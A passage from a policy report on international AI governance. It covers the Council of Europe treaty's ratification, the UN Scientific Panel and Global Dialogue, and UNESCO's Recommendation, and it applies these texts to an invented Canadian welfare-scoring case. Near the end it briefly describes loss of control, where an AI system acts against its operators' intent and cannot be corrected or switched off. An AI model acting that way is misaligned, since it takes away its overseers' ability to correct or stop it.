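Only the EU has ratified the treaty. The European Parliament gave its consent on 11 March 2026, by 455 votes to 101 with 74 abstentions (European Parliament, 2026). The EU then ratified the treaty on 15 May at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău, Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026), twenty months after it opened for signature.

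On 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database still listed 21 signatories, one ratification and no date of entry into force for the treaty. Even if four more signatories had ratified it that day, it could not have taken effect before 1 February 2027. Several web pages wrongly state that it took effect in 2025, when nobody had yet ratified it.

The EU's ratification counts towards the total of five but not towards the three by Council of Europe member states, because the EU is not a member. None of the EU's 27 countries has signed separately. They have less reason to, because under EU law they are also bound by agreements that the EU concludes.

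This makes the threshold harder to reach than the organisation's 46 members suggest. Unless some EU countries join individually, at least three of the four missing ratifications must come from the 19 members outside the EU. The fourth could come from a non-member state such as Japan or Canada. Fifteen of the 19 have signed: Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

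States that did not help to negotiate the treaty cannot join yet. Once it is in force, the Committee of Ministers can invite them, but only if every existing party agrees.

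## What came of the United Nations' proposals?

Two of the UN Advisory Body's proposals became institutions: the UN Scientific Panel, whose 40 experts report on the evidence about AI, and the UN Global Dialogue, a yearly meeting open to every government. Neither can make rules or inspect a company. In 2023 the Advisory Body had also described ways to respond to AI emergencies and to hold states and companies to common norms, but its final report made no specific proposal for either, and the General Assembly created neither. The UN tried to include every government and asked much less of them than the Council of Europe, which was negotiating legal duties for the governments willing to accept them.

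### UNESCO's Recommendation on AI ethics

In 2023 the UN's main text on AI was still UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation. Member states had asked for it in November 2019, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a briefing by Security Council Report, an organisation that follows the Council's work.

The Recommendation is longer than the OECD AI Principles and firmer in places. It rules out using AI for mass surveillance or for social scoring, in which an authority rates people's general behaviour, and states that people should not hand life-and-death decisions to machines. It also makes suggestions for policy areas such as health, education, culture, gender and the environment.

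UNESCO offers governments two main tools for putting this into practice. A readiness assessment covers a country's laws, institutions, skills and infrastructure, and shows where the country is unprepared. An ethical impact assessment examines a single AI system. Before signing a contract for software to allocate school places, for instance, a ministry could use the assessment to work out which children might lose out.

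Roberts and colleagues found low take-up, at under a quarter of member states. This may slightly understate the text's influence, because a government can act on a recommendation without asking UNESCO for help. But the clause on surveillance suggests that adopting the text can commit a government to very little. China accepted the clause along with the other member states, and nobody can bring a complaint against a government that ignores it. The United States was not a member of UNESCO in 2021, so it did not have to decide. It rejoined in July 2023 and has since announced that it will leave again at the end of 2026.

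### The Security Council's first meeting on AI

On 18 July 2023 the Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI, with the United Kingdom in the chair. The Council can adopt decisions that bind every UN member, but it adopted none that day. Security Council Report had expected Council members to disagree about whether the Council should deal with AI at all.

According to the United Nations' press summary of the meeting, *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres welcomed calls from some governments for a new UN body that would gather expertise and make it available to everyone. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the Council that governments could not leave the technology to companies alone. He pointed out that there were no agreed standards for testing AI systems for discrimination, misuse or safety. Yi Zeng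 of the Chinese Academy of Sciences wanted the Council to consider a working group on AI, and said humans should always make the final decision on using nuclear weapons.

China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, supported a "central coordinating role" for the UN and full participation by developing countries, according to the Security Council's official record. He said people should be able to "press the pause button at critical moments" and prevent AI from "running away from us like a wild horse". He also accused "certain developed countries" of building "exclusive small clubs" and obstructing other countries' technology. He named neither the G7 nor the American chip restrictions, but he probably had both in mind.

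Zhang also wanted each country to be free to govern AI according to its own conditions. The central role he proposed for the UN was therefore to coordinate national systems, and the principles he had in mind would not interfere with China's own rules.

The American representative, Jeffrey DeLaurentis, welcomed the discussion and promised to work through the Council and other UN bodies, but he did not take up the idea of a new institution. Most of his examples were American and voluntary, including a framework for managing AI risks and President Biden's meeting with leading AI companies in May. He asked other governments to endorse an American declaration on military AI. He said that no state should use AI to "censor, constrain, repress or disempower people", a remark presumably aimed at China among others.

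The two leading AI powers disagreed about how much the UN should lead, but neither proposed a binding treaty on civilian AI. Mozambique did call for an intergovernmental agreement to govern and monitor the technology. The United Arab Emirates wanted common rules "before it is too late", but warned against rigid ones that would hold back emerging economies.

Brazil's ambassador argued that it was too early to treat AI mainly as a security problem, because companies had developed it mostly for civilian purposes. He thought the General Assembly, where every country has a seat, was better suited to a long discussion. His argument came closest to what followed. The institutions that the UN later created came from the Assembly and are limited to non-military AI.

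### What did the Advisory Body propose in December 2023?

Before governments had agreed on any institution, Guterres gave the UN's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence twelve months to work. Its 39 members came from 33 countries and served as individuals. The United Nations puts the number of nominations at more than 2,000, while the body's presentation, *Governing AI for Humanity*, reports more than 1,800 nominees from 128 countries, perhaps because some people were nominated more than once.

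The interim report came out on 21 December, only eight weeks after the experts started. It set out five guiding principles:

- Everyone should have a part in governing AI and should benefit from it.
- Governance should serve the public interest.
- Rules for AI should develop alongside rules for data, and encourage shared data that anyone can use.
- Governance should be universal, and should connect existing institutions and the people outside government who work on AI.
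- It should rest on the UN Charter, international human rights law and the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for reducing poverty and protecting the planet by 2030.

Tech Policy Press' *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report* objects that these principles are very general and need more work before the UN can use them. They are so general that a government with almost any AI policy could say it was acting in the public interest. However, the article also cites the Advisory Body's sharper warning that AI governance in many countries can amount to "self-policing" by the companies and people who make and use the systems. The article takes this as a call for public regulation.

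The United Nations' *UN AI Advisory Body calls for grounding artificial intelligence in universal principles* (2023) explains that the report's central proposal was a list of seven functions that the world needed somebody to carry out. These ranged from regular scientific assessment to compliance with agreed norms, and the Advisory Body did not rule out that some of those norms might have to be legally binding.

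Listing functions first was a sensible way to avoid an early argument about institutions. Guterres, Sunak and Altman had each compared the body they wanted to an existing agency, which invites the reply that AI is not like the climate or nuclear material. The need for somebody to track dangerous incidents is harder to dispute. But governments could agree with the whole list and then fund only the easiest items.

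### Which functions became institutions?

#### The final report

The Advisory Body consulted through the first half of 2024, holding meetings in Geneva and Singapore. More than 2,000 people took part in over 50 consultations. Its final report, also called *Governing AI for Humanity*, came out on 19 September, according to the United Nations' *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024).

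The High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence made seven recommendations in its report: a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange for AI standards, a network for training officials and researchers, a global fund, a framework for data, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. It grouped most of them under the aims of common understanding, common ground and common benefits. The body also considered an international AI agency with powers to monitor and enforce, but decided not to recommend one yet. It thought governments might need such an agency if the risks became more serious.

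The experts had therefore dropped the hardest functions before governments could reject them. That was probably realistic, given what the United States and China had said in the Security Council. As a result, nobody at the UN was formally proposing the parts of the system that could have constrained a developer.

#### The Global Digital Compact

Three days later, on 22 September 2024, heads of state and government adopted the Global Digital Compact by consensus. The Compact is an annex to a broader agreement, the Pact for the Future, and covers digital technology in general, including internet access and data. In the Compact, governments committed to creating the Panel and starting the Dialogue.

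The Advisory Body published its final report three days before governments adopted the Compact, too late to have much effect on it. Governments had been negotiating the Compact for months, so the interim report and the Advisory Body's consultations probably had more influence.

#### Resolution 79/325

Governments needed another eleven months to agree on the details. Spain and Costa Rica led the talks, and the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote on 26 August 2025. The full text, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), is four pages long and covers both institutions.

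| Function in the interim report | What resolution 79/325 created |
|---|---|
| Assess regularly where AI is heading and what it means | The UN Scientific Panel |
| Make different countries' rules compatible and base them on international norms | The UN Global Dialogue, which can discuss this |
| Develop common standards and ways of managing risk | No body; safe and trustworthy AI is a topic for the Dialogue |
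| Help countries use AI for economic and social benefit | No body; the Dialogue can discuss it |
| Cooperate on skills, computing power and data | No fund; UN agencies are encouraged to help within their budgets |
| Monitor risks, report incidents and coordinate emergency responses | Nothing |
| Ensure compliance and accountability | No body; accountability is a topic for the Dialogue |

The Assembly scaled back even the two proposals it adopted. The Advisory Body had wanted the policy dialogue to meet twice a year, but the Assembly settled on one annual meeting of up to two days. The Advisory Body had also suggested that the Panel publish quarterly research digests. The resolution instead requires one annual report and lets the Panel add shorter briefs if it thinks them necessary.

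Both sides of the negotiation claimed some success. The European Union welcomed the resolution's adoption by consensus and said it had always prioritized the Panel's scientific independence, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of mostly developing countries, Iraq said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" but still expected practical help and a real part in governing AI. The resolution guarantees these countries a place in the discussion but does not guarantee them funding.

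Funding could become a problem for the institutions. The Secretary-General has to support them from existing UN resources, and the Assembly invited governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which must be public. GPAI also relied on voluntary contributions and struggled to keep its staff.

### How independent is the Scientific Panel?

#### Choosing the members

Secretary-General Guterres published an open call that drew more than 2,600 candidates. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office reviewed them, according to *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. Guterres then recommended 40 people to the General Assembly, which appointed them for three years from 12 February 2026.

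The UN General Assembly had told the Secretary-General to look for expertise first, but also for a balance of regions, of women and men, and of countries at different stages of technological development. No more than two members could share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff were not eligible. The final list covers 37 countries. China, Germany and the United States have two members each. China and the United States, which build nearly all the leading models, therefore have a tenth of the seats between them. The Co-Chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. The rules require one Co-Chair from a developed country and one from a developing country.

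Candidates had to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their judgement, and members must keep doing so. The rule does not automatically exclude anyone, so an engineer at an AI company could serve if she disclosed her employer. That is reasonable in a field where many of the best-informed people work for developers, but it makes the quality of the disclosures important.

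The AI Panel's main protection is its control over its own text. Governments approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change line by line, so each has a chance to soften a finding. Resolution 79/325 gives them no such power over the AI Panel. The AI Panel's Co-Chairs answer the Assembly's questions up to twice a year. Its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so members can describe a danger but should not tell governments which law to pass.

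#### Why did the United States object?

The United States opposed the list of proposed Panel members and asked for a recorded vote, calling the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Its representative wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The General Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against it, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the 193 member states did not vote.

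America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

The American objection does not fit the resolution very well, because a panel that may only summarise existing research cannot regulate or stifle anything. A stronger objection would be that scientific assessments often prepare the way for rules, as they did for the climate, so a government opposed to global rules should object early. But the United States had let the resolution pass without a vote six months before, even though it demanded a vote on another text that day. In March 2024, under President Biden, it had also sponsored the Assembly's first resolution on AI.

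Ukraine supported the Panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated. It said he had close links with Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank, and might have a conflict of interest. The Assembly's single vote on all 40 names was a weakness in the process, because a government with a justified complaint about one expert could not reject that person without withholding support from the other 39.

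The United Kingdom made the most practical suggestion, urging the Panel's members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and dealing with differences of opinion. China wanted the Panel to treat help for developing countries as a "core issue". Both requests are legitimate, but they compete for the Panel's limited time.

### What did the Panel report in July 2026?

The Panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its members took office. The report covers seven areas: the science of AI; its uses in society; the economy; security and the environment; human rights and democracy; individual and cultural life; and governance. The United Nations (2026) described it as the first global, independent scientific assessment of AI and expects the first comprehensive report in 2027.

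The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) report states that it represents a "broad consensus" and that no member had to endorse every point. This let 40 people from very different fields and countries finish quickly. It also makes the report harder to use in an argument, because a sceptical government can't tell which findings all the members share and which a few of them doubted.

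#### Concentration and capacity

The report finds that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. Companies in these two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, but use is far lower in poorer countries.

The Panel argued that wider access would not be enough to close this gap. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models and depend on systems they "cannot build, inspect, audit or fully adapt". A health ministry could buy a diagnostic tool without having anyone who can check how well it works in the local language. Training people to check it takes longer than buying the tool, and needs money that the UN process has not provided.

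#### The evidence dilemma

The Panel also said that governments need evidence before they make important decisions about AI, but that the evidence may come too late. This problem also applies to the Panel's own work. One study cited in the report found that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. If that continues, the tasks will become three to eight times as long between one annual report and the next. The shorter thematic briefs could help if the Panel's members, who also have other jobs, have time to write them.

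The report offers less guidance on what governments should do. The Panel found dozens of governance instruments already in use, but considered them fragmented and wrote that they "rarely measure real-world effectiveness". The OECD's policy database and the companies' reports on the Hiroshima code rarely measure it either. The Panel cannot easily do so itself, because its job is to bring together existing research. It has no right to test models, question developers or demand unpublished results, which also limits its warnings about catastrophic risk.

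The report's definition of an AI system closely follows the one the OECD adopted in November 2023, but adds "actions" to the possible outputs, apparently with AI agents in mind. This is modest evidence that the UN is building on the work of the smaller organisations. The definition also gives China and India, which have not adhered to the OECD Recommendation, much the same vocabulary as the countries that have.

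### What did governments agree in Geneva?

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, alongside AI for Good, an annual UN technology summit. More than 3,000 people took part, including delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and representatives of over 1,000 organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, chaired the dialogue.

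They had consulted for six months beforehand and received more than 1,500 written submissions, as the United Nations (2026) announced in June. The programme had four themes: the opportunities and effects of AI, the divides between countries, safe and trustworthy systems, and human rights. The Panel presented its report on the first day.

With so many participants, there was little room for negotiation. Three-minute statements from every delegation would have taken more than eight hours. In January, *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, had warned against two days of "scripted national statements". It recommended treating the first two Dialogues as a single process, with the serious work done between them.

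#### The Co-Chairs' summary

The Co-Chairs published an 18-page summary on 8 September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of "emerging convergence":

- AI could do a great deal for development, provided that governments weigh its risks and that countries build their own capacity as well as gaining access.
- Lasting gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions affect which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so they call for investment and cooperation.
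- Everyone should consider human rights throughout the life of an AI system, and the protection of children in particular.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

These points are the two ambassadors' own reading of the discussion. Governments did not negotiate the wording, so none of them has promised anything, and the word "emerging" allows for some of them to disagree. The chairs of a UN meeting could also be expected to make the fourth point.

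The four areas include no common safety threshold, duty to report incidents, sum of money or deadline. Governments and companies still disagree about what the main risks are, which safeguards AI needs and who should set them, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). Any actual rule would have to settle these questions. The Dialogue did show that nearly everyone was willing to discuss them in the same place, which had been uncertain after the American vote in February.

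Child protection was a recurring theme. The G7 had discussed it at Evian three weeks earlier and had been more specific. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes G7 commitments that included age-appropriate systems and coordinated action against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Few governments would publicly oppose protecting children, so the G7 was probably more specific because seven governments can agree on measures more easily than a larger group can.

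### Does including everyone produce only vague agreement?

The most common criticism of the UN's approach is that a universal agreement can go no further than the least willing country will accept. Suppose 193 governments are negotiating a rule on reporting serious AI incidents. One wants companies to report within three days, another would accept a month, and a third rejects any duty to report. If the text needs everyone's consent, the drafters have to satisfy the third government, and they might end up encouraging "timely information-sharing where appropriate", which every government could sign because it wouldn't require any company to change what it does.

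The results so far largely support this. The Assembly kept military AI out of the resolution and told the Panel not to prescribe policies. The summary of the Geneva meeting contains little that a government would have disputed in 2023.

However, small groups produce vague texts too. Disagreement over how strictly to regulate companies weakened both the Hiroshima code and the Council of Europe's treaty, and it would remain a problem even if the UN had only ten members. UNESCO's Recommendation also shows that a large group can agree on clear wording, since 193 countries accepted its fairly clear statement against social scoring, although it had no way to make them act on it.

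Universal membership does not always give each country a veto. The Assembly appointed the scientific Panel against the wishes of the United States. But a majority vote could not make American companies follow a safety standard if their own government opposed it.

Defenders of the UN point to its legitimacy. AI systems affect people in every country, but most governments belong to neither the G7 nor the OECD. The Center on International Cooperation argues that the UN's advantage is that it combines universal membership with political legitimacy, which lets countries meet on formally equal terms. Guterres similarly argued that the Panel would let states take part "regardless of their technological capacity". *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) calls the Dialogue a rare opportunity at a time when other routes to cooperation are narrowing.

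Including every country also has practical benefits. China belongs to none of the other four bodies, so any arrangement that needs both Chinese and American developers has to start outside them. And governments are more likely to follow rules they helped write than rules set by a group of richer countries.

Legitimacy has value only if it eventually produces results, and an equal seat does not give a country equal influence. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) points out that advanced chips, computing infrastructure and AI capabilities remain concentrated in the United States and China. A developing country can have as much speaking time in Geneva as the United States and still have no say over which models American companies release, or to whom.

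The criticism is therefore much stronger against the Dialogue than against the Panel. The Panel's members can publish a finding that some governments dislike because governments do not negotiate the text, whereas the Dialogue's text needs their agreement. The Dialogue's next session, in New York on 3–4 May 2027, will be a harder test than the first because this time the Co-Chairs must hold consultations with governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. The results will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that begins in September 2027, when governments can also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue should continue.

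## How would each text apply to one case?

If a Canadian government agency wrongly refused someone a benefit because of an AI system, none of the five bodies' texts would currently give that person an enforceable right. The OECD AI Principles fit such a case well but are not binding. The Framework Convention is not in force, and the G7 wrote the Hiroshima code for a different kind of AI.

| Text | Whom it addresses | Legal force | AI covered | What it protects | Who checks | After a breach |
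|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | Governments that adhere, and anyone who builds or uses AI | Not binding | All AI systems | Human rights, safety, inclusive growth | An OECD committee, mostly using governments' own evidence | No penalty |
| Hiroshima code | Developers | Voluntary | "The most advanced AI systems" | Mainly the safety and security of models, but also human rights | OECD staff check that reports are complete, not that they are true | The OECD can remove a company from its list |
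| Framework Convention | Governments and the EU | Binding on those that ratify, once in force | Systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law | Those three things | National oversight bodies and a conference of governments | Remedies under national law; talks between governments |
| UNESCO Recommendation | Member states, and others indirectly | Not binding | Systems that process data in a way that resembles intelligence | Human rights, dignity, diversity, the environment | Member states report on themselves | No penalty |
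| GPAI's declarations | GPAI's member governments | Not binding | AI in general | No protections of their own; GPAI relies on the OECD's values | Nobody | Nothing |

### An invented case

A company sells a Canadian federal agency a system trained on past welfare claims. It scores each new claim from 0 to 100 for the risk that the claimant does not qualify. Officials usually refuse claims that score above 80.

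A woman with two part-time jobs applies. One of her employers has reported the same wages twice, the system counts both reports, and her claim scores 86. An official looks at the file for a minute and refuses the claim. She does qualify, but the refusal letter doesn't mention the score or the income figure behind it.

Canada belongs to the G7, the OECD, GPAI and the UN. It signed the Council of Europe treaty in February 2025 but has not ratified it. Under Canadian law, the woman may be able to appeal the refusal or ask a court to review it, so the international texts matter only if they add something to what that law provides.

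It matters that the system learned from past claims, because the Council of Europe's explanatory report distinguishes AI from simpler software that follows rules "defined solely by natural persons". If officials had written a fixed rule to refuse anyone with a recorded income above a set limit, the treaty probably wouldn't cover the software, even though she would have lost the same benefit because of the duplicate wages.

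### What should the agency and the company have done?

#### Under the OECD AI Principles

The Principles apply to both the agency and the company. The OECD's definition of AI actors includes those that "deploy or operate AI", so the agency could not say that the system was solely the company's responsibility.

Under principle 1.5(c), the company and the agency should have managed the risks throughout the system's life, cooperating where appropriate. Cooperation would have helped here, because the company knew how the model treated income and the agency probably knew that employers sometimes report wages twice. Principle 1.5(b) calls for records that would let someone trace the score of 86 back to the duplicate entry.

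Principle 1.2(b) calls for safeguards such as human oversight. An official made the final decision, but looking at a score for a minute is poor oversight if he couldn't see how the system produced it.

Principle 1.3 would help the woman most. Under 1.3(iii), the agency should have explained the data and factors behind the score in plain language, "where feasible and useful". Under 1.3(iv), which doesn't have that condition, it should have given her information that would let her challenge the result. A letter stating the income figure would probably have been enough for her to notice the mistake.

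The Principles still give her no right or remedy, because she cannot complain to the OECD and the agency faces no penalty for ignoring them. Canada's own rules require an impact assessment, which is more useful to her because she could use it to check whether the agency had considered errors in income data.

#### Under UNESCO's Recommendation

Cole explains that UNESCO's Recommendation is mainly for states and only indirectly for others. It still calls on everyone involved in an AI system's life cycle to respect its principles. Five of its ten principles are clearly relevant here: fairness and non-discrimination, privacy and data protection, human oversight and determination, transparency and explainability, and responsibility and accountability. Canada should have reflected these in the rules for its agencies, and the agency could have used UNESCO's ethical impact assessment before it bought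 the system. The company should have designed the system so that the agency could explain and correct its scores.

This welfare score estimates whether one claim meets the conditions for one benefit. It does not rate the woman's general behaviour, so it differs from the social scoring that the Recommendation rules out. It would come much closer to social scoring if the company added data on her shopping habits or her friends' debts.

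The Recommendation gives her no enforceable right either. Member states must report regularly on how they have implemented it, according to the Polish National Commission for UNESCO's *Sztuczna inteligencja 4*. But Canada could report in detail on its policy on AI in government without mentioning her case or any other individual decision.

#### Under GPAI's declarations

GPAI's declarations add almost nothing, because its ministers offered applied projects rather than rules for agencies or companies. GPAI's experts might have produced a useful study of welfare software, but it would not have bound the agency. Since GPAI's purpose was to put the OECD's principles into practice, the woman would do better to cite those principles directly.

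#### Under the Hiroshima code

The Hiroshima code may not apply to this case, because the G7 wrote it for developers and the agency uses the system but did not develop it.

The company is a developer, but the code probably doesn't cover its system. The code applies to "the most advanced AI systems", including the most advanced foundation models and generative AI. In *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025) call this definition tentative and think the G7 probably kept it flexible to allow for future advances. There will be borderline cases, but a model that scores claimants on their income and work history is unlikely to be one.

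If the company built its product on another developer's large language model, for example to read payslips and letters, then the code would cover that developer. Under action 1, the developer should have tested the model for risks including harmful bias and discrimination. Under action 3, it should have published the model's "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use", in terms clear enough for organisations deploying the model to interpret its output. If the developer had listed benefit decisions as an inappropriate use, both the company and the agency would have had a clear warning.

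It is less clear whether the code would also cover the company that adapted the model. The G7's guiding principles would fit better because they also apply to organisations that only use advanced systems, so in this version of the case the agency could fall under the principles but not the code.

Even then, the code would do little for the woman. Action 2 encourages developers to let users and other outsiders report problems, but a developer could fix the fault without anyone reopening her claim. No action requires anyone to tell her about the score, explain it or compensate her. The closest statement in the code is that companies should act in line with the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which businesses should help put right any harm they have caused.

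Habuka and Socol de la Osa propose adding ways for people to get redress for harm from AI, and guidelines for governments that use it. Both would help her, but they would also make the code much broader than the one the G7 wrote for developers.

#### Under the Framework Convention

Canada does not have to apply the treaty yet. As a signatory, it must not defeat the treaty's purpose, but one faulty welfare system would hardly do that. Even so, the treaty's provisions closely match the case.

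Article 3(1)(a) would cover the agency, and also the company if it ran the scoring system on the agency's behalf. If the company only sold the software, it would be less clear whether the article covered it. But the explanatory report mentions public procurement, so the agency would still have to consider the treaty's requirements when buying and using the system.

Under the risk rules in Article 16, Canada should have required a test, where appropriate, before the agency first used the system. A test on a few hundred old claims from people with several jobs might well have revealed the problem.

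Under Article 14(2), the agency should, where appropriate, have given the woman enough information to contest the decision. Article 15's safeguards could include human review. The Council of Europe's explanatory report adds that the people responsible for that review should, where appropriate, have the competence, training and authority to do the job. The official who refused the claim would probably not have met this standard if his managers expected him to follow the score.

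### What if one fact were different?

#### Canada ratifies the treaty

Canada's ratification alone would not help the woman, because the treaty still wouldn't have the five ratifications it needs to enter into force. Canada would have accepted the duties in Articles 14 to 16, but they would not yet apply.

The government would have to declare, by ratification at the latest, how it intended to deal with private companies. Ratification would also help the woman politically, because she or an organisation supporting her could ask why a federal agency was still ignoring standards that Canada had formally agreed to meet.

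#### The treaty enters into force

If other governments supplied the missing ratifications, the treaty would enter into force, but it would bind Canada only once Canada had ratified it too. The rest of this example assumes that the agency refused the claim after the treaty had become binding on Canada, because treaties do not normally apply to earlier events.

To benefit from the information rules, the woman would need to show that the system could significantly affect human rights. The explanatory report lists welfare benefits among the uses of AI whose effects could become human rights violations, which supports her case. However, Canada would decide whether this system met the threshold.

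She would also have to show that the score had at least "substantially informed" the decision. That would be fairly easy here, because the official spent a minute on the file and followed the usual practice for scores above 80. If he had studied her payslips and reached his own conclusion before seeing the score, the agency would have a much better defence.

The general right to a remedy in Article 14(1) would be harder to use, because it covers only violations of human rights, and a mistake about wages may be only an administrative error. Her case would be stronger if the same fault mainly affected people with several jobs, and most of them were women or recent immigrants. She could then argue that the system was discriminatory, which Article 10 is meant to prevent.

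Under Article 14(2)(c), Canada would have to give her an effective way to complain to a competent authority. According to the explanatory report, effective redress may in some situations include complaints by public interest organisations. This could matter because one person may not notice a pattern that is obvious to an organisation with several hundred similar cases.

According to the report, the independent oversight body that Article 26 requires can be a unit inside government, as long as it has enough distance from the people it oversees. A unit that reported to the head of the welfare agency would probably fail that test.

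All these duties would fall on Canada as a state. The woman would normally need a Canadian law implementing them before she could rely on them in a Canadian court. If Canada never passed one, another party could raise the matter through negotiation or at the Conference of the Parties under Article 29, but governments are unlikely to start a dispute over a single welfare claim.

Canada's provinces run most social assistance. If a provincial agency had refused the claim, and Canada had used the reservation for federal states in Article 33, the federal government might only have had to recommend the relevant provisions to the province. Two people refused by identical software could then have different protection, depending on whether they had applied to a federal or a provincial agency.

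#### The user is a private bank

Suppose Canada has ratified the treaty and it is in force. A bank uses a similar system to score loan applicants and refuses the woman a loan because of the same duplicate wages. The bank is not acting for the government, so Article 3(1)(b) applies, and her protection under the treaty depends on Canada's declaration.

If Canada had chosen to apply Chapters II to VI to private actors, it would have to ensure much the same access to information and complaints as in the welfare case. If it had instead chosen "other appropriate measures", it could rely on its existing banking rules or even a voluntary standard for lenders. The explanatory report lists both creditworthiness and welfare benefits as sensitive uses, so the negotiators recognised the risk in both sectors but let governments treat the two sectors differently.

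The line between the two sectors can also be hard to draw. If the government paid the bank to assess applications for a public loan scheme, it would be acting on the government's behalf, so Article 3(1)(a) would apply to that part of the bank's work.

Who uses the system matters much less under the other texts. The OECD AI Principles apply to a bank that operates AI just as they do to an agency. The Hiroshima code wouldn't cover an ordinary scoring model in either case.

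#### The country is Norway

Norway, like Canada, has signed the treaty but not ratified it, so a Norwegian welfare claimant would have no more rights under it today than a Canadian one. The bank example would differ because Norway has declared that it will apply Chapters II to VI to private actors, while Canada has made no such declaration. Norway could still amend its declaration. It cannot use the reservation for federal states, because it is not one.

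Whatever happens to the AI treaty, a claimant in Norway could also go to the European Court of Human Rights after going through the Norwegian courts. She would need to show a violation of a right in the European Convention on Human Rights, such as the right to a fair hearing. An incorrect income figure would not be enough by itself.

Norway is not in the G7, but nothing in the Hiroshima code depends on where a developer's customers live.

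### Texts for states and texts for developers

The Framework Convention and UNESCO's Recommendation mainly set out how states should protect people, so a system's effect matters more than how capable it is. The Hiroshima code sets out how companies should develop and manage their most capable models. A simple scoring system that does serious harm can therefore fall under the Convention but outside the code.

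The OECD AI Principles are harder to classify. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, describes them as applying primarily to government in its entry *OECD AI Principles (May 2024 update)* (2024), and describes the G7 code as applying primarily to the private sector. The government label is right for the Recommendation as a whole, since governments adhere to it. But it is less accurate for the five principles used in this case, which are addressed directly to everyone who builds or operates AI.

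Addressing developers directly has a practical advantage. A company can start following the Hiroshima code immediately, whereas a treaty affects a company only after a government has ratified it and taken domestic measures. A developer can also correct a fault in its model for every customer at once, while a successful complaint in Canada might help only the person who made it.

Even if a company tests its model thoroughly, protects it from theft and publishes its limitations, an agency could still refuse claims without checking them. A good appeals system can correct a wrong decision, but it cannot stop someone from stealing a powerful model.

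The woman also needs the company to give information to the agency, and the agency to pass it on to her. The code encourages developers of advanced AI to inform the organisations that use it, and the treaty would require governments to make sure that affected people receive information. But if the company refuses to reveal how its system calculates scores, perhaps to protect a trade secret, the agency may have little to pass on. The OECD's principle 1.5(c) addresses this problem most directly by calling for cooperation between suppliers and users, but it is not binding. The agency could make cooperation a legal duty by requiring it in the contract before buying the system.

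## Did any of them address the dangers of advanced AI?

Of the five bodies' 2023 texts, only the Hiroshima code listed the gravest dangers of advanced AI, and it left developers to decide what to do about them. The plainest warning that year came from outside the five, in a declaration that China also signed at a British summit.

### Which dangers?

Misuse is the danger that worries security officials most. A capable model could help someone with little training make a biological weapon or break into a power company's computers. Another danger is loss of control, in which an AI system does something its operators never intended and they cannot correct it or switch it off. Researchers also worry about very large failures, such as hundreds of banks relying on one model that makes the same mistake in all of them at once.

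An appeals system is of little use after an epidemic, so safeguards against these dangers have to work before a model is released, and sometimes during its training, when often only the developer knows what the model can do.

### What did the 2023 texts contain?

#### The OECD AI Principles

At the end of 2023 the OECD principle on safety covered "foreseeable use or misuse", and the risks for AI actors to manage were "privacy, digital security, safety and bias". Those terms cover cyber-attacks, but the principles didn't mention weapons or systems that resist their operators. The Recommendation noted that an operator may decide to retire a system at any point while it is running, but it assumed that the operator would be able to do so.

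The 2024 clause on overriding, repairing or decommissioning a system partly filled this gap. In its summary of the revision, the OECD describes this being done "by human interaction", but the clause itself doesn't include those words. A company could therefore comply by having one AI system shut down another, which may be sensible where a person would react too slowly. Another principle calls for human oversight in general terms, but the clause doesn't specify whether a human must make the final decision.

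#### The Hiroshima code

Under the first action in the G7 code, developers "commit to devote attention" to seven risks when they design their tests, "as appropriate":

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, including whether a model makes them easier to develop for people outside governments
- offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software
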